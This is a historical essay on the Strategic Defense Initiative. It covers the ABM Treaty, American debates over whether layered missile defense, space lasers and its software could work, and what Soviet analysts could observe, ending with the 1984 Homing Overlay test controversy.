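# Soviet assessments of the Strategic Defense Initiative and the dispute over whether it could work

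## What the United States announced in 1983 and why missile defense worried its rival

The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was an American research program on ways to destroy Soviet nuclear missiles in flight, before their warheads could reach the United States or its allies. President Ronald Reagan announced the idea in a televised speech on March 23, 1983. The next day Senator Edward Kennedy criticized "reckless 'Star Wars' schemes", which gave the program its nickname. The United States spent about $30 billion on the program, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *They Called It Star Wars* (2012), and never deployed the defense Reagan had described.

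Many American scientists said from the start that such a defense could not work. Soviet scientists also had doubts, and a commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov thought it unlikely that anyone would deploy even prototypes of beam weapons before about 2000. Yet Soviet leaders made SDI a central issue at two summit meetings, and in July 1985 they approved large research programs in response. Pavel Podvig, in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, a study of internal Soviet documents, notes that former Soviet officials usually claim they saw the program's limits very early, but also admit that it seriously worried the leadership. Gerold Yonas, in *Sword of Heat*, a memoir of his years as SDI's chief scientist, recalls a December 1986 conference in Germany where American critics wanted to end the program. The German participants went home wondering why Moscow was so worried about something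 "worthless".

### Deterrence by retaliation and the ABM Treaty

Even a doubtful missile defense could cause alarm because of how the two countries kept from attacking each other. Ray Caldwell (1985) summarizes the history in *Star Wars*, a review written for a State Department seminar. Until the late 1950s the Soviet Union had no significant means of striking the United States, and American leaders could threaten massive nuclear attack at little risk to their own cities. Soviet long-range missiles ended that advantage, and by the mid-1960s Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had moved American policy to "mutual assured destruction", which accepted that both countries were vulnerable and tried to make that vulnerability a source of stability.

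A first strike is an attack meant to destroy most of the other side's nuclear forces before it can use them. A retaliatory strike is whatever attack the victim can still deliver with the forces that survive. If each side can be sure of delivering a devastating retaliatory strike, neither has anything to gain by attacking first. Deterrence therefore depends on the surviving forces, and each government watches for anything that might weaken its ability to retaliate. More accurate enemy missiles would destroy more of its weapons on the ground, and enemy interceptors would stop more of the weapons it managed to launch.

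The United States and the Soviet Union both worked on missile interceptors during the 1960s, and Americans argued over whether they would be safer if both sides defended their territory or if both agreed not to. President Nixon chose the second option in 1972 by signing the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. The two governments limited themselves to two fixed, ground-based sites each, and later to one. They also agreed not to develop, test or deploy defenses based in space, in the air, at sea or on mobile launchers on land. Laboratory research remained legal. The Soviet Union kept a system around Moscow, which by the mid-1980s was the only working one in the world.

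The case for the treaty was partly strategic and partly technical. In the White House's *Presenting the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1985), a secret directive on how officials should explain the program, Reagan recalled that American officials at the time of the treaty had also believed that neither side could build an effective defense. That belief made defenses easy to give up. Reagan argued for SDI on the grounds that new technology had made the belief outdated and that the bargain should be reconsidered.

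An American shield that could stop an all-out Soviet attack was at best a distant hope. But a weaker shield might still be useful if the United States struck first, because it would have to stop only the Soviet missiles that survived, which would be fewer and less well coordinated. A rival such as the Soviet Union can therefore see a purely defensive system as part of a plan of attack, whatever its owner intends. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies* (1985), written for Congress, argued that stability in a crisis depended on whether Soviet leaders might expect an American first strike, and that they might still expect one even if American policy forbade it.

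American officials reasoned the same way about Soviet defenses. In the 1985 directive, Reagan warned that the defenses around Moscow and elsewhere gave the Soviet Union a growing ability to blunt American retaliation, especially if a Soviet first strike had already weakened it.

### The speech and the founding of the program

Most of Reagan's address on March 23 was a routine defense of his military budget. The passage on missile defense was added late. Robert McFarlane, the deputy national security adviser, drafted it, Reagan reworked it by hand, and few senior officials knew of it until shortly before the speech. In *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative*, Reagan (1983) said that the threat of retaliation had worked for more than three decades but was a sad way to live, and that it would be better to save lives than to avenge them. He called on American scientists to find a way to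 make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete".

Reagan's commitments were more modest than his language. He ordered work to define a long-term research program but named no weapon or design. He said the task might not be finished before the end of the century, and he promised to keep the nuclear deterrent in the meantime and to stay within the ABM Treaty. He also conceded the objection the Soviets would later raise, that defenses paired with offensive weapons "can be viewed as fostering an aggressive policy, and no one wants that."

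In a *Pravda* interview on March 27, 1983, the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov accused the United States of seeking a first-strike capability and intending to deprive Soviet forces of the ability to retaliate. He added that the negotiators of the ABM Treaty had inseparably linked offensive and defensive arms. In *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union to the Department of State*, the American ambassador, Hartman (1983), called the interview's tone the sharpest from the top Soviet leader in some time.

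Two days after the speech, Reagan issued a directive ordering a research plan and a study of what missile defense could contribute to American strategy (Reagan Library, 1983). The Defense Department gave the work to two outside panels. James Fletcher, a former head of NASA, led some fifty scientists and engineers, who judged the new technologies promising enough to justify a broad research effort. Fred Hoffman's panel, which studied strategy, could not say when or whether a full defense of the population would be possible. It focused instead on how a partial defense might make Soviet planners less certain that an attack would succeed.

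Reagan established the program on January 6, 1984, with the White House directive *Strategic Defense Initiative* (1984). Its stated purpose was to demonstrate the "technical feasibility" of relying more on defense, with the main emphasis on weapons that did not use nuclear explosions. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger put Lieutenant General James Abrahamson of the Air Force in charge in March and signed the charter of the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization on April 24. According to the Defense Department's *Report to the Congress on the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1985), Fletcher's panel had recommended about $2.4 billion for the first year, the department asked for $1.8 billion, and Congress granted $1.4 billion.

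The goal also became less clear. Reagan had spoken of replacing the threat of retaliation, and he kept saying he wanted to protect people, not missiles. By 1985, as Caldwell observed, most officials were describing a defense that would let some missiles through but still strengthen deterrence. The program's managers promised only enough knowledge for a future president and Congress to decide, in the early 1990s, whether to build anything. A Soviet analyst in 1984 therefore had no system to assess, only a budget, a list of technologies and an ambition that Americans themselves described in several ways.

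### The flight of a missile and the layers of a defense

Earlier American systems had tried to hit warheads near the end of their flight. SDI's planners wanted to attack missiles along the whole path from launch to impact, which they divided into four phases. The times below are the Defense Department's estimates of how much time a defense would have in each phase to act against a long-range missile.

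| Phase | What happens | Time to act | What helps the defense | What hinders it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boost | The engines lift the missile out of the atmosphere | 150 to 300 seconds | The flame is easy to see, and one hit destroys everything on board | Very little time, and possibly a great many launches at once |
| Post-boost | A small vehicle, the "bus", releases warheads and decoys | 10 to 300 seconds | An early hit still removes most of the load | The target is much fainter, and is worth less after each release |
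| Midcourse | Warheads and decoys coast through space | About 1,500 seconds | There is time for several attempts | Sensors must pick out the warheads among the decoys and debris |
| Terminal | The warheads fall back through the atmosphere | 20 to 50 seconds | Air drag separates light decoys from heavy warheads | Each interceptor site can protect only a small area |

Several layers of defense are attractive because their effects multiply. In the department's example, each of three layers lets through 10 percent of the warheads that reach it, so one warhead in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) gets past all three. A single layer would have to be almost perfect to match that, and would probably cost more. The calculation holds only if the layers fail independently. If all three relied on the same warning satellites and an enemy blinded those, all three could fail together.

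The later layers of a missile defense depend on how well the defense performs in the boost phase. A missile can carry ten or more warheads along with many decoys, so each missile that escapes the first layer leaves the later ones with between ten and several hundred objects to sort out. Destroying missiles early also disrupts the attacker's timing, because planners cannot know in advance which missiles will get through. But the Defense Department calculated that in a mass launch, the weapons might have to destroy ten or more missiles per second, delivering a few million to tens of millions of joules to each.

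To meet these demands, the researchers turned to space and to directed-energy weapons, which damage a target with a beam. A laser would burn through or soften the missile's thin skin. A particle beam would heat the inner workings of the missile or warhead, but neutral particles cannot pass through the atmosphere, so they could not reach a missile still inside it. The researchers also studied weapons that destroy by impact: small homing rockets, and rail guns, which use electricity to fire a projectile at very high speed. Any of these weapons, if stationed in orbit, would be the kind of defense that the two countries had agreed in 1972 not to develop or test.

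### Three questions inside the word "feasible"

Americans who argued over whether SDI was feasible were often answering different questions. Whether a component works is a question of physics and engineering, such as whether a laser can burn through metal at the required distance or an interceptor can find and hit its target. The Office of Technology Assessment found in 1985 that no known physical law prevented building the parts of a layered defense, but that many of them still had to improve by factors of ten or more.

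A missile defense can fail as a system even if its individual parts work. The Pentagon's director of defense research and engineering (DDRE) had drawn this distinction two decades earlier. The DDRE's *Assessment of Ballistic Missile Defense Program* (1961) calls the prospect of protecting American cities against a mass attack "bleak", but not because a missile is impossible to destroy. The whole system has to find, track and destroy thousands of objects within half an hour, the first time it is used in earnest, against an opponent who has spent years preparing to defeat it. In the report in the Reagan Library, the Defense Department listed possible Soviet responses: build more missiles and decoys, harden missiles or make them harder to detect, and attack the defense directly. It also argued that several of these measures were unproven and might weaken the missile force that adopted them.

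Whether missile defense could work also depends on what it is meant to protect. Congress's analysts thought existing technology could do a good deal to protect missile silos, where a defense is useful even if many warheads get through. But they did not think any defense could save nearly all American cities if the Soviet Union faced no limits on the weapons it built.

A missile defense also has to be judged on cost. Suppose that adding one more warhead to an attack costs the attacker *A*, and that stopping it costs the defender *D*. If *D* is larger than *A*, the attacker can overwhelm the defense and spend less doing it. If *D* is smaller, the attacker spends more on each added warhead than the defender spends to stop it, and so has a reason to negotiate. The Reagan administration accepted this test in the 1985 directive, which said that the White House would judge defenses desirable only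 if they could survive attack and were "cost-effective at the margin". A defense could pass this test and still be unaffordable, because the country would first have to pay for a version that could meet the missiles already in place.

People who agreed that an interceptor had destroyed a missile in a test could still disagree about whether a missile shield would cost more than the means of defeating it, because neither has been built. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, supported SDI. Its paper *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* argued that computers, sensors and launches into orbit would keep getting cheaper, while missiles, a mature technology, would not. The paper also cited, as an extreme, a Soviet estimate that a highly effective set of countermeasures would cost 1 to 2 percent as much as the defense. By that estimate, countermeasures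 costing $1 billion to $2 billion would cancel a $100 billion shield.

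## Why many American scientists said the defense could not work

The Pentagon's experts and the scientists who opposed SDI both assumed that a defense would need several layers and that its success would depend heavily on the boost phase. Both also knew that nobody could yet build the weapons, but they drew different conclusions from these points.

James Fletcher's panel worked through the summer of 1983, and the Department of Defense published its unclassified summary the next April as *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (1984). The panel considered attacks ranging from fewer than 100 missiles to more than 3,000 launched simultaneously, carrying over 30,000 warheads. It argued that the question was worth reopening because technology had changed since the 1960s, when engineers had no reliable way to hit a missile in its boost phase, could not tell decoys from warheads in space, and lacked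 computers that could manage the battle. By 1983, the panel said, they had several candidate weapons for the boost phase, better sensors, and interceptors that might destroy a warhead by hitting it. It expected the hardest problems to take ten to twenty years of research and called the challenges "great but not insurmountable".

That same month the Office of Technology Assessment published a much gloomier study by the physicist Ashton Carter, *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space* (1984). Carter drew on full access to classified research and concentrated on beam weapons for the boost phase. He judged the prospect of a perfect or near-perfect defense "so remote that it should not serve as the basis of public expectation", but left open whether a weaker defense would be worth having. Supporters of SDI attacked both the study and the office that commissioned it. According to the Heritage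 Foundation's *Reassessing the Office of Technology*, concern about the office's fairness led Senator Orrin Hatch to ask the Senate Ethics Committee to review its operations.

### The arithmetic of layers

The Defense Department's example assumed layers that each stopped 90 percent of the warheads, but supporters also made the case with weaker layers. In the version Caldwell reports, three or four layers that each stopped 80 percent would let through 1 percent or less. In an attack of 10,000 warheads, 2,000 would get past the first layer, 400 past the second and 80 past the third, which is 0.8 percent. A fourth layer would reduce the 80 to 16.

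Eighty warheads aimed at cities would still be a catastrophe. Carter estimated that 5 megatons exploded over the ten largest American cities, equivalent to ten half-megaton warheads, could kill several million people and wound more than 10 million. The physicist Richard Garwin and John Pike of the Federation of American Scientists wrote in *History and current debate* that a defense that stopped 90 percent of warheads would be "beyond experience". They expected that even against such a defense, Soviet planners would respond by giving up their least useful targets and concentrating the remaining warheads on the others.

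The figure of 0.8 percent also depends on the layers being independent. Carter thought they were not, mainly because each layer has a limited stock of interceptors, bought for an attack of a certain size. Suppose that planners equip the second layer to fire at 2,000 warheads and the third to fire at 400, and that 80 percent of shots succeed. Now let the first layer stop 60 percent of the attack instead of 80:

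- The second layer faces 4,000 warheads, fires at 2,000 and destroys 1,600.
- The third layer faces the remaining 2,400, fires at 400 and destroys 320.
- The other 2,080 warheads get through.

Simply multiplying the rates (0.4 × 0.2 × 0.2) would have given 160. A modest shortfall in the first layer has overwhelmed the other two, even though they worked as designed.

Layers can also help each other. The Fletcher panel argued that any one Soviet countermeasure would affect only one phase of the defense, and Carter accepted that an attacker would need countermeasures that worked together. For example, a missile that finishes burning low in the atmosphere escapes many boost-phase weapons, but the air there is too thick for releasing the lightweight decoys the attacker needs to confuse the midcourse layer. Simple multiplication is still not valid, because how much the layers help or hurt each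 other depends on the attack.

### How many lasers the defense would need

A laser in low orbit spends most of its time away from the missile fields. When it passes over them, it has to destroy the missiles one after another. These two limits give a simple estimate of how many satellites a boost-phase defense requires.

Let *M* be the number of missiles launched at once, *t* the time the beam must stay on each one, *T* the time during which a rising missile is exposed to attack, and *f* the share of satellites in position to fire. Each satellite in position can destroy *T*/*t* missiles, so the defense needs *M* × *t*/*T* satellites in position. Dividing by *f* gives the total number in orbit:

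*N* = (*M* × *t*) / (*T* × *f*)

Carter calculated how long a hypothetical 20-megawatt chemical laser with a 10-meter mirror would have to hold its beam on a missile to destroy it. At 4,000 kilometers the beam would make a spot 1.3 meters wide and take 6.6 seconds to deliver 10 kilojoules to each square centimeter, about what he thought a carefully designed missile could withstand. At 2,000 kilometers the spot would have a quarter of the area, so 1.7 seconds would be enough. He used 1.7 seconds as his average.

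Carter assumed that the missiles would burn for 180 seconds and that the defense would lose 30 of those seconds confirming the attack and waiting for the missiles to climb. About 3 of every 32 satellites would be near enough to the Soviet Union to fire. For 1,400 missiles, roughly the Soviet force of the time, the formula gives about 170 satellites. Carter got 160 because he rounded at intermediate steps. He allowed no time for swinging the beam from one missile to the next.

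The total is very sensitive to the assumptions, as Carter showed by changing them one at a time.

| Change | Effect in the formula | Satellites needed |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | | 160 |
| Missiles burn as slowly as the Soviet SS-18 | *T* rises | 90 |
| Twice as many missiles | *M* doubles | 320 |
| All missiles based in one region | *f* falls to 1 in 32 | 500 |
| Missiles six times as resistant to the beam | *t* rises sixfold | 960 |
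| Missiles burn out in about a minute or less | *T* falls to 20 to 40 seconds | 800 to 1,600 |
| Laser 100 times as bright | *t* falls | 20 to 30 |

The Soviet Union controlled most of these variables. Studies for the Defense Department had found that a missile about the size of the American MX could burn out in less than a minute if it gave up a quarter of its payload. Carter put the cost of 1,400 small new missiles based in one region at $21 billion. To match them with 500 lasers for the same money, the United States would have had to build, launch and maintain each laser for $42 million. He also estimated that the fuel and equipment to destroy 1,000 missiles would fill about 1,000 space shuttle flights.

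Supporters thought such comparisons understated the difficulties the Soviet Union would face. *Moscow's Many Problems in Countering a U.S. Strategic Defense System*, a Heritage Foundation paper (Huber, 1985), argued that moving the missiles into one region would be prohibitively expensive because the Soviet Union would have to replace almost its entire system of bases. It added that more distant lasers could also attack the missiles by holding their beams on each one for longer. It also said that protective coatings and spinning missiles would be little use against weapons that destroy by shock or collision. But these replies did not remove the problem of time, since a laser needs longer to destroy each missile from farther away, and fast-burning missiles shorten the time available.

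The best-known dispute over how many lasers the defense would need began with the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group whose study panel included Garwin and the Nobel laureate Hans Bethe. Its March 1984 report, *Space-Based Missile Defense*, gave a figure of about 2,400. The group soon reduced this to 800, and later in the year to about 300. Supporters of SDI treated the corrections as proof that the critics had been careless or even dishonest. Robert Jastrow, an astrophysicist who championed SDI, publicized a calculation from the Livermore weapons laboratory that about 90 satellites would be enough.

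Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions about the lasers and the missiles, and some from geometry. Carter placed his lasers in clusters of five, so adding more did not bring them closer to their targets. Physicists at Livermore and at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory spread theirs out. Doubling the number of evenly spaced satellites halves the area each has to cover. The time needed to destroy a missile is proportional to the square of the distance, so it is also roughly halved. Each satellite can then destroy twice as many missiles, so twice as many satellites can handle four times as many. By this reasoning, the number of satellites needed grows only with the square root of the number of missiles.

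The square-root rule holds if the Soviet missiles are scattered over a wide area. If they stand close together, only a few satellites can get near them at any moment, and the number of satellites needed again rises almost in proportion to the number of missiles. The critics had overstated the number of satellites at first, but their larger point still held because the Soviet Union could arrange its missiles in whatever way suited it.

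### The gap between the laboratory and the weapon

Even the lowest of these estimates assumed lasers that nobody had built. In November 1983 the council of the American Physical Society, the main professional body of American physicists, authorized a study of how much more development beam weapons needed. Physics Today reports that Richard DeLauer, then the Pentagon's research chief, endorsed the idea of an independent review. Nicolaas Bloembergen of Harvard and Kumar Patel of AT&T Bell Laboratories led the group, which included scientists from the Air Force and the weapons laboratories. The group published its findings in April 1987.

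In *Report to the APS of the Study Group on Science and Technology*, Bloembergen, Patel and Avizonis compared what each type of weapon had achieved with what a boost-phase defense would require.

| Weapon | Achieved by 1987 | Further improvement needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen or deuterium fluoride laser | More than 200 kilowatts | At least 100 times the power |
| Iodine laser | 5 kilowatts | At least 100,000 times the power |
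| Excimer laser, which fires ultraviolet pulses | About 10 kilojoules in a pulse | At least 10,000 times the energy |
| Free-electron laser | Peak power of about 1 megawatt at the relevant wavelength | 100,000 to 1 million times the peak power |
| Neutral particle beam | Sufficient particle energy, at about 1 percent of the required current | 100 times the current |

The group found similar gaps in the supporting equipment. A laser on the ground, for instance, would need a mirror with more than 10,000 adjustable parts to correct for turbulence in the air. Experiments had used mirrors with fewer than 100, and only at low power. The improvements also had to work together, since a more powerful beam would be useless if it destroyed its own mirror. The group did not rule out beam weapons, but said that no one had enough information to decide and that an informed decision would take at least a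 decade of intensive research.

The Heritage Foundation's *Why the Physicists' SDI Study Is Flawed* (1987) objected that the group had not justified this timetable and had drawn conclusions about SDI as a whole from a study of beam weapons alone. The objection to the timetable is weak, because the Fletcher panel had expected its critical problems to take as long or longer, and Yonas told the critics at the 1986 conference in Germany that answering the important questions would take at least ten years and several tens of billions of dollars.

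The complaint about scope is stronger. The physicists had acknowledged that they had not reviewed homing rockets, costs or software. But while they worked, the SDI office shifted its near-term plans from beams to interceptors that destroy their targets by collision. According to Physics Today, George Pake, who headed the committee that reviewed the study, pointed this out when he sent the study to the society's council. The study is therefore strong evidence about the beam weapons that had dominated discussion of the program since 1983, but provides little evidence about the system that the program's managers were most likely to build first.

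Gregory Canavan of Los Alamos disputed the physics in the American Physical Society (APS) study of directed energy weapons. He published a 70-page paper that was more optimistic about beam weapons, then debated ten technical issues with the study's chairmen, Bloembergen and Patel. Their joint paper with Canavan, *Debate on APS Directed Energy Weapons Study*, sets out both sides.

Supporters also cited earlier predictions of failure that had proved wrong. Defense Secretary Weinberger recalled that President Truman's chief of staff had said in 1945 that the atomic bomb would never go off, and that Vannevar Bush, the government's wartime head of science, had dismissed the long-range missile. Carter replied that the builders of a missile defense would face an opponent who could study their design and change the problem, whereas the obstacles to building the bomb and the moon rocket had stayed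 the same.

### Satellites as targets

An opponent's most direct countermeasure would be to attack the defense itself. Carter thought large battle stations in low orbit would be very hard to protect. They follow predictable paths, are too big to hide, and are too expensive to duplicate freely. The attacker chooses when to strike and needs to destroy only enough stations to open a gap over the missile fields. A laser that can destroy a missile thousands of kilometers away can also destroy a satellite, so an opponent with the same technology could use it against the stations.

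The Fletcher panel had also called the survival of the satellites "potentially a serious problem". It proposed protecting them the way ships and aircraft were already protected, with armor, evasion, decoys, larger numbers and weapons for self-defense. Huber added that satellites could change orbit, use stealth technology and enforce a "keep-out zone" by destroying any intruder. An attack on them would also warn the United States that missiles were coming, so American forces could go on alert before the first warhead landed.

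Carter had already tested the keep-out zone in a thought experiment. A zone of 100 kilometers around each station might protect it from space mines and small rockets. The zone would have to extend thousands of kilometers to protect against Soviet lasers in nearby orbits, so the United States would have to control most of the space near the earth in peacetime.

Huber's strongest suggestion was that 2,000 small weapon carriers would generally be better than 50 huge ones, because an attacker would then have no small set of vital targets. This answered much of Carter's objection, but it did not suit lasers that needed mirrors 10 meters wide and tons of fuel.

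### Software that no one could test

The Fletcher panel estimated that managing the battle would take about 10 million lines of code, and expected the software to be harder to develop than the hardware. Carter was fairly optimistic about computing speed and communications. He worried more that nobody could test the complete system in realistic conditions, and that it would probably have to start fighting on its own because people would have at most a minute to decide.

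David Parnas, a prominent software engineer, turned this worry into the best-known technical argument against SDI. He had long worked on military software and did not object to defense research. In 1985 he joined a panel advising the SDI office on computing and resigned within weeks. He explained why in a set of short essays that *American Scientist* published that autumn.

Parnas began with the difference between software and other engineered products. A bridge that can carry 10 tons and 20 tons will almost certainly carry 15, so engineers can test a few cases and trust the ones in between. Programmers can't test software this way, because a single wrong character can make a program fail in one situation while it works in every other, and a large program can meet far more situations than anyone could test. They make large systems reliable by letting people use them and correcting the failures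 that appear over months or years.

The computer scientist David Parnas argued that SDI's software could not be made reliable by testing and correcting it in use. Its programmers would not know exactly what Soviet missiles, decoys and countermeasures looked like, so they could not write a firm specification. They could not rehearse a nuclear war, and a real one would be over before they could correct anything. Parnas considered proposed remedies, including mathematical proofs of correctness, artificial intelligence and programs that write programs, and concluded that none would overcome these problems. He argued that no one could ever have good reason to trust the software, though he did not claim that it would certainly fail. The United States therefore could not give up its nuclear deterrent, he argued, and the Soviet Union could not safely ignore the defense.

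The rest of the panel, known as the Eastport group, disagreed and reported in December 1985 that the software was feasible if the SDI office designed the whole defense around it. The group said a centrally controlled system would be too complex, but a loose network of semi-independent units could keep working when some of them failed, and engineers could test the units separately. Other supporters pointed to the telephone network, which was huge and ran reliably despite errors. Parnas answered that separate units still have to cooperate in a battle, and that testing each one reveals little about how they will behave together. Unlike a missile defense, the telephone network had also been in daily use for decades, and no one was trying to destroy it.

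The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988) was closer to Parnas's view. The office's analysts saw a significant probability that the defense would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a real war. The Eastport group had shown how to reduce that risk, but not how a president could know that it was small. Such doubts about the software rule out a shield that is supposed to replace deterrence, but they are less damaging for a defense that only has to make an attacker unsure of success.

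### Research, partial defenses and Nitze's test

Many supporters had this second purpose in mind. Robert Cooper, the director of the Pentagon's advanced research agency, said in 1983 that if a defense stopped only half of the incoming missiles, Soviet leaders could have no confidence in a first strike. Three years later, at the conference in Germany, he told Yonas that nothing new in missile-defense science supported Reagan's vision of protecting everyone. The two statements are compatible because the first was about a partial defense that would deter an attack, and the second was about a defense that would protect the whole population.

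Suppose Soviet planners aim two warheads at each of 1,000 American missile silos, and any warhead that gets through destroys its target. Without a defense, they destroy every silo. If a defense stops half the warheads at random, it stops both warheads at a quarter of the silos, so 250 missiles survive to retaliate. To destroy at least 95 percent of the silos, the planners would need five warheads for each, or 5,000 instead of 2,000. They would also have to guess how well the defense would work.

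The defender of missile silos has another advantage over the defender of cities, which Carter illustrated with ten silos and ten attacking warheads. If the defender wants to save only one silo, and chooses it at the last moment, a single perfect interceptor is enough. But if the ten targets are cities, and the defender wants to save all of them, each city needs ten interceptors of its own, or 100 in total, because the attacker might aim all ten warheads at it. If the attacker adds ten more warheads, the defender of the silos needs one more interceptor and the defender of the cities needs another 100.

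The critics did not deny this. Carter answered that ground-based interceptors could already do such limited jobs, so there was no need to gamble on lasers in space. Garwin and Pike objected to the reliance on uncertainty. They expected each country to overestimate the other's defense and underestimate its own, and so to build more missiles than it needed. The caution that supporters hoped would deter a Soviet attack could therefore also lead the Soviets to build more missiles.

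It was also hard to argue that SDI would fail, because it was a research program and its managers had not promised to build anything. By Yonas's account, he told Vice President Bush and Secretary of State Shultz that the program was a long-term effort with no clear path to deployment. At the end of the Fletcher study, he had concluded that a defense's effectiveness would depend partly on whether the Soviet Union agreed to limit its offensive forces. DeLauer had said more bluntly in May 1983 that "with unconstrained proliferation, no defensive system will work." This was close to the critics' own position. It made a good case for research, but it also meant that the defense's success depended on Soviet cooperation.

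In a speech in Philadelphia in February 1985, Paul Nitze, a veteran arms negotiator who advised Reagan and Shultz, said the administration would deploy a defense only if it was survivable and cost-effective at the margin. He warned that a vulnerable defense would be a tempting target and would make a first strike more likely. The White House adopted both criteria in a directive later that year. They gave official standing to the two objections Carter had pressed hardest, and the laser stations he analyzed would have failed both tests against the Soviet responses he considered.

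The supporters' best answer to the critics' objections came after the main debate. In the late 1980s Lowell Wood and his colleagues at Livermore proposed "Brilliant Pebbles", several thousand small interceptors that would orbit separately, each with its own sensors and computer, and destroy missiles by flying into them. In 1990 the SDI office made the idea the center of its plans for space. The interceptors needed no giant mirrors or laser fuel, and an enemy would have to find and destroy thousands of cheap targets. The design also followed the Eastport group's advice about software, because each interceptor could act largely on its own.

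Small interceptors are at a disadvantage because rockets are much slower than beams. Carter analyzed rockets fired from satellites in 1984, and the same geometry applies to Brilliant Pebbles. He calculated that the United States would need about 400 interceptors in orbit for each missile the Soviet Union added, if the missiles were like the MX and based together in one region. If the missiles burned out in 50 seconds, an interceptor 400 kilometers up could not reach them in time even by flying straight down. It would have a better chance against the bus, which stays within reach for several minutes but releases warheads during that time. To exploit the interceptors' slowness fully, the Soviet Union would have had to replace its slow-burning missiles with new ones, which Carter estimated would cost $10 million to $15 million each.

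## What Soviet analysts could observe of American progress

Soviet analysts could study an unusually open program. The Government Printing Office sold the Fletcher panel's summary to the public, Congress openly debated each year's budget, and American physicists published their disagreements. Lakoff and York (1989) wrote *A Shield in Space*, a long critique of SDI, from the public record, and thanked the program's staff for "sometimes remarkably candid" explanations that had given them material to criticize. However, the detailed results of the most sensitive experiments were secret.

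A Soviet background paper for the Reykjavik summit of October 1986 lists as its sources classified material from military intelligence and the KGB, work by the Academy of Sciences and the defense ministries, and the Soviet and foreign press. Holloway published a translation in *The Soviet Preparation for Reykjavik*, though it is not certain which agency wrote the paper. The paper admits that reliable information was lacking and that some American weapons might therefore appear "somewhat exaggerated".

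At first, Soviet analysts had little to study. Podvig found that in 1983 neither the Soviet leadership, the military, nor the defense industry appreciated the scale of the American program. The commission that supervised the defense industry planned about 20 meetings for the third quarter of that year, none of them on Reagan's initiative. In an earlier version of the study, Podvig (2013) dated the first internal Soviet estimates that specifically considered SDI to about 1985, by which time the public record had begun to grow.

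| Year | What an observer could see | What it showed | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | Reagan's speech; three failed attempts to hit a dummy warhead in space | The president wanted a defense | Everything about its design |
| 1984 | The Fletcher and Carter studies; a successful hit in June | An interceptor could find and strike one warhead | Decoys, large attacks and the boost phase |
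| 1985 | A chemical laser in New Mexico destroyed a missile stage fixed to the ground; a weak laser in Hawaii tracked the space shuttle | A strong beam could break a missile's body at short range, and a weak one could follow a cooperative target | Doing both at once, from orbit, over thousands of kilometers |
| 1986 | Two rocket stages collided in orbit | Homing worked between two spacecraft prepared for the test | Reaching missiles launched without warning |
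| 1987 | The American Physical Society's study; a first design based on interceptors | Beam weapons were far from ready | Whether the interceptors could survive and be affordable |
| 1988 | The Office of Technology Assessment's doubts about software | No one knew how to prove that the system would work | Whether a limited defense would be useful anyway |
| 1989 | A small particle accelerator operated in space on a research rocket | The machine could survive a launch | A beam strong enough to damage a missile |

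All the successful tests concerned components, so an analyst could accept every announced success and still agree with the American critics.

### The Homing Overlay test

The June 1984 hit in the Army's Homing Overlay Experiment was the most impressive of these results. The Army had begun planning the experiment in 1976, well before SDI, to test whether an interceptor could find a warhead by its heat and destroy it by colliding with it. Earlier interceptors carried nuclear warheads because they could not get close enough to destroy a target any other way.

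*The Homing Overlay Experiment* (2007), an account by the Army's missile-defense historians in The Eagle, describes how the test worked. The Army launched a dummy warhead from California toward Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific, about 4,500 miles away. A radar near Kwajalein detected the warhead about 20 minutes into its flight, and the Army then launched the interceptor on a modified Minuteman missile. Above the atmosphere, the interceptor's computer predicted where the target would be and pointed an infrared sensor at that part of the sky. The sensor found the target, and the interceptor steered into its path and opened a 13-foot net of metal spokes to make a hit more likely.

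The first three interception attempts failed, but on June 10, 1984, the fourth interceptor struck its target more than 100 miles up, at a combined speed of over four miles per second. Amoretta Hoeber, a senior Army official, announced, "We tried to hit a bullet with a bullet and it worked."

The test showed that components could achieve a precision many people had doubted was possible. It provided much less evidence about whether a national defense could work. The homing vehicle weighed 2,600 pounds and met a single target, on a path the Army had chosen. It also attacked late in the target's flight, so the test had no bearing on the boost phase.

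In August 1993 the *New York Times* reported that the successful fourth test had been a fraud. Scientists on the project said they had rigged it to protect the project's funding. Suspicion centered on a radio beacon aboard the target, which might have guided the interceptor to it. According to the Los Angeles Times' summary, *Congress, Soviets Fooled on 'Star Wars,' Paper Says*, four unnamed former Reagan administration officials described a program to feed Moscow "half-truths and lies". They said the false information had also reached Congress, and that the deception had helped persuade the Soviet Union to spend tens of billions of dollars.

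Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), found that a deception plan had existed but had not produced the hit. GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994) explains that the Defense Department had planned to make near misses look like hits to influence Soviet views of American capabilities. The plan was in place for the first two flights, did not affect the outcome of either, and ended before the third. Some of the deception equipment stayed on the target afterward, but the auditors concluded that the collision, not an explosive charge, had destroyed the target. They also found that the interceptor had steered by its own infrared sensor. The Army's historians add that the beacon helped the test range track the target, and that the interceptor carried no receiver for its signal.

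The auditors found that the Army had made the target easier for the infrared sensor to see. They considered this reasonable because engineers were unsure how well the sensor would perform. But the Defense Department had not told Congress about the change or about the deception plan. The hit was therefore genuine evidence that homing could work, but weaker evidence that the same sensor would find a Soviet warhead.

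The claim that the deception drove Soviet spending has much less support. The plan was first used in February 1983, before Reagan's speech, and never produced a false hit for Moscow to believe. In *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*, Yonas speculates that American disinformation may have prompted the alarming advice Gorbachev received, and points to an earlier CIA operation that had passed faulty technical information to Soviet intelligence. But he cites no Soviet document connecting such material to SDI. Asked in an interview about Robert McFarlane's reported description of SDI as a great "sting operation", Yonas replied that "there was no sting, there was no plan".

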